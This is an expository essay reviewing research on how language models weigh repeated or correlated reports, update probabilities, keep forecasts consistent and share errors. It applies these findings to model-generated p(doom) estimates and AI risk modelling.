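Opus and Sol had been giving the right answer in almost every world. They followed the rule perfectly, and their answers got worse because it made them discard four good reports out of six. Suppose the prior is 50% and all six reports are "yes". If the reports' errors are independent, the odds of yes are 1.86⁶, or about 41, a probability of 98%. The rule keeps only one report from each of the two sources, which lowers the odds to 1.86², or 3.4, a probability of 78%. An average squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

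Luna's answers improved even though it mostly didn't follow the instruction. Its 165 matches with the rule overstate its compliance, because in 164 of them the two sources' earliest reports cancelled out and the rule's answer was the prior, which Luna often repeated anyway. Where the rule's answer differed from the prior, Luna matched it in 1 world out of 415. Luna's answers improved because they had started further from the truth than the rule's, and the instruction moved them closer to the truth without making them equal to the rule's.

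The instruction helped Luna most and Opus and Sol least, but a user who checks only whether the model followed it could conclude the opposite.

The rule is meant for models like Haiku. Without the rule, Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight without the rule | Effect of the rule on Haiku's error |
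| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | rises by 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.6 | rises by 0.007 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 | falls by 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | falls by 0.030 |

At full correlation, Haiku counted three copies as nearly three separate facts. The rule removed almost all of this error, but it tripled Haiku's error at zero correlation. Knowing only that several reports share a source isn't enough to tell which row of the table applies.

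Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which told the model that a copy or rewording adds nothing but that different reports from one source may add something, depending on how they arose. The note did not raise any of the four models' error by more than 0.0002 at any level of correlation. It is the safer choice when nobody knows how much the reports overlap, but it does little to correct real overcounting. At full correlation it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the strict rule.

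Gao, Li and colleagues found a small drawback of the same kind in *Copies or Sources?* (2026), as Shao and colleagues report. Telling a model where its reports came from could also weaken its response to documents that weren't copies, by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. At a starting probability of 50%, that is one to three percentage points.

### Which results were preregistered

Shao and colleagues registered their plan on 28 October 2026, before collecting the main data. It named two confirmatory tests, both on the average of the four models. The first checked whether the models, on their own, adjust the weight of agreeing reports as the correlation changes. They did, with an average score of 0.26 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.34), where ignoring the correlation would score 0 and exact reasoning would score 0.43. Most of the adjustment came from Opus and Sol. The second checked whether listing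 the reports under source headings helps more when they are copies than when their errors are independent, and found no difference.

The compliance counts and the gains of individual models are descriptive results, outside those two tests. This hardly matters for Opus and Sol, because a model that starts from the exact answer and then follows the rule must lose the information the rule discards. It matters more for Luna, because the interval for its gain runs from 0.006 to 0.022 with independent errors but includes zero at the other three levels.

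Real evidence also never comes with a stated correlation. In a later exploratory run, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact parameters and described the dependence with one of four verbal levels. Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 worlds and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 when given the exact parameters. The drop shows how much the stated numbers had helped more than it shows a failure of reasoning, because no model could have recovered the exact figures from a verbal description.

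### Copies, rewordings and search results

In a test closer to ordinary reading, Metales and colleagues made up false claims about fictional people, attributed them to fictional news outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The models had only the reports to judge by, and they accepted true claims about fictional people at nearly the same rates as false ones. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

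| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that all reprint one story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models at the top treated reprints as confirmation, and telling them that the reports were reprints made no significant difference. Acceptance of the false claims fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4 when there were ten copies rather than three. It also depended on the variety of outlets. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

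Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but seems to have overcorrected. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, and Pro had accepted 64% of the claims when each was backed by a single report. With the note, it accepted none. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, Pro chose it for every claim that came with the note, so it may have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about how to count the reports.

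In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) showed four small models the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. The direction of the effect held when the researchers kept the number of slots and the length of the prompt fixed. A search tool that returns a paper's abstract, methods and results as three hits may therefore give that paper more influence than one that returns the same text as a single hit.

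Larger models can do much better, though not reliably. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented scenarios with conflicting reports and measured how often a change in the evidence changed the model's choice. Qwen3.5-27B behaved roughly as a careful reader would. Repeating a report moved its choices by 2 percentage points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation moved them by 6. Giving that speaker their own observation instead moved the choices by a further 59 points.

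A separate observation also shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points in that comparison. But in another set of scenarios, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, making the evidence independent shifted Sol's choices by less than 1 point. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by about 70 points or more in both. A model that responds to independence in one test may therefore not respond to it in another, although these conflicts had no single correct answer, and a larger shift isn't always better.

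Asking a model whether two papers share a source doesn't reliably show how it weighs them. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B could identify the source with the better track record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the two sources' records didn't change its choices. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. Models gave too much credit to separate papers from one clinical trial, and recognizing the shared trial didn't ensure that they allowed for it.

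### Whether models update correctly at all

A model can reach the correct probability from three copies of a report by making two mistakes that cancel: it gives each copy a third of the proper weight, then counts the copies as three separate reports. The same model would update far too little on three independent reports, so it helps to know how well models update on evidence in general.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models' belief updates with the likelihoods the models themselves assigned. In one example, a speaker has been discussing literature, and the model gives the probabilities that the speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The speaker then mentions a preference for social observers. The model assigns a probability to that remark given each author. The ratio of these two probabilities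 is the Bayes factor, and the odds between the authors should be multiplied by it.

Bigger models did this more consistently. In the results Imran and colleagues list, the correlation between the expected and actual shifts ranged from 0.48 for the smallest model, a version of GPT-2, to 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen model. But every model updated too little. On the logarithmic scale, the actual shifts rose only 0.30 to 0.48 times as fast as the expected ones. The figure for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.46, which means that evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 would multiply the odds by only about 2.9. Imran and colleagues don't know why. They tested only models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current products.

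*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) found that models still generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, recent models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also write and run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. One test used invented classes of protein and invented experiments to tell them apart, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

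This fits the results of Shao and colleagues, who ran Opus and Sol with a low level of reasoning and Haiku and Luna with none, but it doesn't show how a model would handle ten overlapping papers. Filbry and colleagues treat experimental results as conditionally independent given the hypothesis and the choice of experiment, so their models never had to correct for a shared source. Reasoning and code let a model do the calculation correctly, but someone still has to include the dependence in it.

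### Training for Bayesian behaviour

Developers can also train a model to update properly. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. One version had been trained on the user's true choices, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant starts out not knowing the user's preferences.

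The version trained on the ideal assistant's imperfect guesses agreed with that assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the user's true choices. The untrained model was close to the one in three expected by chance. The comparison somewhat favours the first version, because the score is agreement with its own teacher. But the first version's mistakes were also more sensible. When it got a recommendation wrong, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the worst choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the version trained on true choices. A plausible reason is that the assistant's guess shows what the evidence so far supports, while the true choice reveals what the user wanted.

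In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to avoid double counting. They wrote sets of matched transcripts in which some reports only relay an earlier observation and others add a new one. They described the links between reports in the prompt. Ordinary training gave the model the correct probability for some of the transcripts. Their method also penalized the model when a relayed report changed its answer or a new observation changed it by the wrong amount.

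After eight relays of old information, the estimates of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary training had drifted by about 1.01 in log-odds on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. With the new method they drifted by 0.09, enough to move it from 50% to 52%. The error in the model's response to new observations also fell by 41%, so it wasn't simply ignoring everything. A second small model, Phi-4-mini, gave similar results. The new method used 13 transcripts from each set and ordinary training used seven, so part of the gain may come from seeing more examples. The reports were also artificial and always labelled with their origin, which news articles and papers about AI often aren't.

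### A test to run before relying on a model

Anyone who plans to use a model's probabilities can measure how it counts. The test needs a claim that the model has no other information about, such as one concerning an invented company, and a fresh conversation for each of four questions:

1. How likely is the claim, with no report?
2. How likely is it, given one report?
3. How likely is it, given three articles that all reprint that report and state this openly?
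4. How likely is it, given three reports by people who each checked the facts separately and never spoke to one another?

The number of reports that the model is in effect counting is

n = (log-odds after the reports − log-odds with no report) / (log-odds after one report − log-odds with no report)

Suppose a model gives these answers.

| What the model has seen | Its answer | Reports it is counting | Correct answer, given its response to one report |
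| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No report | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| One report | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| Three reprints | 65% | 2.0 | 40% |
| Three independent reports | 67% | 2.1 | 83% |

This model counts reprints twice and gives independent reports too little credit, so it barely tells them apart. A user who tested only the reprints would have concluded that the model was too credulous, and one who tested only the independent reports that it was too cautious. A count below 1 for the reprints would mean that the model was overcorrecting, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The 83% is calculated on the assumption that the three people are equally reliable and that nothing could have fooled them all, so a count somewhat below 3 is defensible in the last row.

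Models' answers vary, so it is worth asking each question about ten times and averaging the log-odds. The prompts should also be similar in length, and the user can pad the shorter ones with unrelated reports. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant padding alone cut one model's sensitivity to the order of the evidence from 42 points to 16. A further version should reword the reprints, and another should not say that they are reprints, to test whether the model can tell.

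The same comparison works on real material. For the claim that advanced AI systems tend to learn deception, the user could supply one paper, then three news stories about that paper, and then three papers that used different models and scenarios. Nobody knows the exact answer, but the news stories should move the estimate only slightly beyond where the paper left it, and the three papers should move it further.

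If the model fails, removing copies before it sees them is more reliable than telling it to discount them. Metales and colleagues planted false claims in a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each detected group of copies. For outright copies, the share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 accepted fewer false claims by a similar margin, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. The method's weakness is that it can miss copies. Software that compares wording found none of 200 articles that another model had rewritten. A second detector, which looks for names that don't appear in the earlier report, caught most such rewrites but only 17% of real articles derived from a common source.

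When reports from the same source overlap only in part, keeping just one repeats the mistake in the count-once rule. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises reviewers to link all the reports of one study and keep what is useful in each, as Krishna and colleagues note. A user can likewise combine everything the write-ups of each experiment add into one entry, then ask the model for one Bayes factor per entry.

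The test result is specific to the model and prompt used. In another exploratory run, Shao and colleagues added a sentence telling the models not to show their reasoning. Haiku's answers shrank from about 189 tokens (word fragments) to 15, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

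## Testing language models' probabilities for consistency and shared error

A model that counts repeated reports correctly can still give stage probabilities that contradict one another. Someone who uses a model to estimate the probabilities in a stage product can check for this with the chain rule before the outcomes are known. The model's probability for A, multiplied by its probability for B given A, should equal its probability for both A and B.

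### Turning a misfit into a score

Suppose a user asks a model three questions in separate conversations. It gives a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2040, a 40% chance of a catastrophe by 2060 if it does, and a 10% chance of both. The first two answers imply 20% for both, not 10%. A bettor who could trade at the model's odds would make three bets:

| Bet | AGI and catastrophe | AGI, no catastrophe | No AGI |
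| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy a $100 ticket on both, for $10 | +$90 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Sell a $100 ticket on catastrophe, for $40, with a refund if there is no AGI | −$60 | +$40 | $0 |
| Sell a $40 ticket on AGI, for $20 | −$20 | −$20 | +$20 |
| Total | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |

The bettor makes $10 whatever happens, without knowing anything about AI. If the model's third answer had been 20%, no set of bets could have guaranteed a profit.

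At fixed prices the bettor could repeat these bets forever, so the profit measures the misfit only if something limits it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, let the prices move as the bettor trades. Writing a for P(A), b for P(B|A) and c for P(A and B), the guaranteed profit is then

score = −2 log(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)))

with natural logarithms. The example scores 0.020. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about the score of a model that gives an event 50% and its negation 60%.

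In the example, trading stops when the three prices reach 46%, 31% and 14%, which are consistent with one another. Whatever happens, these revised forecasts have a better total logarithmic score than the originals, but an individual forecast can still score worse. If AGI arrives by 2040, 46% will score worse than 50%.

### From 2024 to the current models

Language models did poorly in early tests. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people. Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of consistency check on 2024 models. One of the better models, OpenAI's o1-mini, failed the check in the table above on 41% of question sets taken from forecasting websites and 66% of those made from news articles. It failed the simpler check on an event and its negation more than half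 the time.

Models that did better on the conditional check also forecast more accurately, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. The correlations were much weaker for the negation check (0.60 and −0.36). One reason may be that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. When Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's answers with the prices at which trading stops, the model became more consistent on the checks used to find those prices, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

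The best current models do much better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven of them short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources, and asked directly for the probability of a claim. Potash also asked for the probability of each state of a hidden fact, such as whether a source is careful or careless, and the probability of the claim in each state. Multiplying the two probabilities for each state and adding the results gives a second estimate of the claim's probability, which is how the estimator with easy and hard alignment got her total. On average, the direct answers differed from these sums by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

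The other models had larger gaps, and for several of them rewording the question didn't remove the gaps. A large gap is still a useful warning, because for every model, answers with a large gap were at least twice as far from the truth as answers with a small one. Longer reasoning on the same question made no detectable difference to the gap.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about a share's return on the next trading day, putting 14 overlapping questions in separate conversations. One model gave 40% to a small fall, 38% to a small rise and 82%, instead of 78%, to one or the other. Their score is the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at the model's odds. It also equals the largest change any answer would need if the whole set were made consistent with the smallest possible adjustments. The score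 averaged 0.2 percentage points for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models again tended to be more accurate.

GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the questions linked two shares or several days, and when the prompt included an irrelevant note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. It became almost perfectly consistent when all 14 questions came in one prompt. If the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) saw all the possible outcomes of an event together, that may be why the paper reports excellent consistency for most of them. An estimator testing a model should therefore ask for the three numbers in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the model can multiply the first two numbers to get the third, so the check would test only its arithmetic.

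### Making forecasts consistent and more accurate

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts. The trained model failed fewer of Paleka's consistency checks, although the training did not target consistency.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took forecasts by GPT-5.1 with access to news and generated related questions (the opposite outcome, the rival outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of the same event). They then trained a small model to reconcile the answers, given the reasoning behind each one. The table compares this method with simpler ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

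| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations between stricter and looser versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Mathematical adjustment to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

In the last row, the forecasts became perfectly consistent but less accurate, so asking a chatbot to reconcile contradictory numbers may make them worse. Without the reasoning, the trained model's gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Averaging ten runs achieves more than two thirds of the gain without training. Yuan and colleagues didn't include conditional probabilities among their constraints, so nobody knows yet whether the method would repair a stage product.

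Consistent probabilities can also be wrong, or play no part in what a model recommends. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated these two faults. They showed models a table of past cases, asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case, and separately asked for a decision with stated costs for each kind of mistake. With at most one feature per case, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models made no costly errors when they reasoned first. With five features, losses appeared even in models that had been perfect on the simple cases, and most came from wrong probabilities. (Part of this may be a misunderstanding, because the losses shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers against a different rule that also fitted the table.)

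They then trained a small model in several ways. Rewarding accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve its decisions, and rewarding good decisions barely improved its probabilities. So if a model gives a p(doom) of 5% and also recommends a policy, the user can't assume that the recommendation follows from that estimate.

### The conjunction fallacy in models

The problem about Linda the bank teller is a bad test for a language model because it and its answer appear all over the internet. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested whether a decision model called Jev thought a person was more likely to hold a certain job, or to hold that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times but got an edited version with the same logic wrong all 500 times, giving the correct option a probability of under 3%. Memorization is the obvious explanation,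 though the result alone doesn't prove it.

Potash's hardest items are a better guide to the risk in a stage product, because each claim was a conjunction of invented facts and the prompt described the reliability of the evidence only in words. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers differed from what its answers about the parts implied by an average of 0.80 in log-odds, enough to move 50% to 69%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was 0.16, enough to move 50% to 54%. Haiku tended to rate the whole conjunction too high relative to its parts, the direction Tversky and Kahneman found in people, but Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to rate it too low. An estimator therefore can't correct for this by adjusting every model's answer in the same direction.

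### Why five models are not five experts

Asking several models protects less against error when the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

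Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the five most accurate models therefore tends to select models that make similar errors.

Shared errors make agreement among models weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose five models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and all five agree, they are right more than 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that all five give the same wrong answer on 4.5% of the questions, and that their errors on the rest are independent. Each model is still right 70% of the time overall, and two models that are both wrong now agree 60% of the time, as on the leaderboard. But when all five agree, they are right only 82% of the time.

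Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to giving a probability. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for equally correlated sources, five such models provide as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above about 1.5. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic because the study measured errors against human ratings, so any mistake in a human rating counts as an error that all the models share.

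The newer models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) did no better in this respect. When several failed on a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which model is right.

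Nobody can measure the errors in p(doom) this way. But the models were trained on many of the same arguments about AI risk, and probably on the same published estimates. If five of them output 5%, I would treat that as only slightly stronger evidence than 5% from one model.

### Asking a model to split a forecast into stages

The evidence on whether splitting helps is mixed, partly because people use the word for different things.

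Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had a model write three to five subquestions for each of 500 forecasting questions, then research and forecast the subquestions. A second model read the subquestions, research and forecasts before giving a final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Answering the subquestions involved extra research, done two days later, so the gain may have come from the added information rather than from splitting the questions.

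Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 37 prompts, without added research, on four models that are now old, including GPT-4o. Telling a model to break the event into parts did not significantly change accuracy, and the average forecast was 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the plain question. Telling it to use Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts significantly worse. Potash's models did compute a total from the parts, but that total was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39% to 49% of items, depending on the model.

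Forecasts made by multiplying a model's numerical updates have had similar trouble. The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) records a prior and one update for each factor, which makes the forecast easy to inspect, but it multiplies the updates assuming that the factors are conditionally independent. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), updating with Bayes factors estimated by a model was less accurate than letting the model revise its probability as a whole.

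The most extreme combined probability comes from *CHAIN* (2026), a system that generates causal routes to an outcome and combines them as if they were independent. On one question, 39 routes gave a probability of 99.999%, which independent routes would reach with a 26% chance each. The same base model had given 35% when asked directly. CHAIN blended the 99.999% with a more cautious estimate of 60% and reported 84%. The event did happen, so the final answer was more accurate than the direct one. But a "disjunctive" argument for doom produces the same kind of extreme figure when it ignores overlap between the routes.

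None of this settles whether a model's answer falls as someone splits an event into more stages. In Schoenegger's experiment the model could give any final number, whereas the multiple-stage fallacy arises when someone multiplies the stage probabilities together. A proper test would use several hundred resolved questions, all from after the model's training data ends, about events that require several steps, such as a bill becoming law. The experimenter would give the model the same background material each time and ask for a direct forecast, then ask for conditional probabilities with the event split into two, four and eight stages, and multiply the probabilities within each split.

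The fallacy would show up as a steady fall in the forecast probability as the experimenter splits the same questions into more stages, from two up to eight. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would show which version was most accurate. The experimenter should also split the event not happening into stages, to see whether the forecast probability of the event then rises.

### Model-supplied numbers in a risk model

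SaferAI, a research organization that builds quantitative models of AI risk, already uses language models as estimators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that a panel of human experts can need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model. As a substitute, it describes having a language model play a series of cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert analyses a step of an attack, gives a probability and summarizes the reasons. The modellers run the language model at a setting that makes its answers vary, then aggregate them.

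SaferAI's precautions, including a Bayesian network, address dependence between the steps but not between the estimators. If the underlying model is wrong about how hard it is to evade detection, every expert it simulates will probably be wrong in the same direction, and the spread of their estimates will reflect how much the answer varies with the prompt rather than how uncertain it is.

Different prompts add a little variety. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of Gemini 3 Pro judge how 1,499 questions had turned out. The two copies with identical prompts disagreed 70 times, and the copy with a different prompt disagreed with each of them about 100 times. A better safeguard is to compare the simulated panel with a real one, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does for its estimates of how much AI adds to the total risk.

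### What forecasting skill says about p(doom)

Language models are now very good at forecasting questions that resolve within months. Paleka and colleagues note that models generally did poorly compared with human forecasters until 2024, but Yuan and colleagues describe forecasting systems built on language models as now competitive with human experts.

A model's p(doom) perhaps deserves as much trust as an expert forecaster's, but neither has a track record on human extinction. Ordinary forecasting scores are also a poor measure of accuracy on small probabilities. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 50 of them concern events with a true chance of 1%. A forecaster who says 10% for all 50 is wrong by a factor of ten, but this worsens the expected Brier score for the whole test by only 0.0004. In Bosse's test of about 1,500 questions, the best model scored 0.134, with a 95% interval from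 0.123 to 0.146. That interval is far wider than 0.0004, so a forecaster could overstate every rare risk tenfold and still rank near the top.

Distant questions may be harder in other ways too. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, its inconsistency was more than three times as large as for the next day, although the wording of the questions also changed. And while a model forecasting next month's news can't have been trained on the answer, a model asked for p(doom) has probably been trained on Carlsmith's estimate, so averaging its figure with his may count his estimate twice.

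A good short-term forecasting record is more relevant to the early stages of an estimate than to the later ones. For example, a model's record of forecasting whether AI companies delay a release after a failed safety test can support its probability for a stage about deployment, but gives much less support to its probability that a deployed system could permanently take control.
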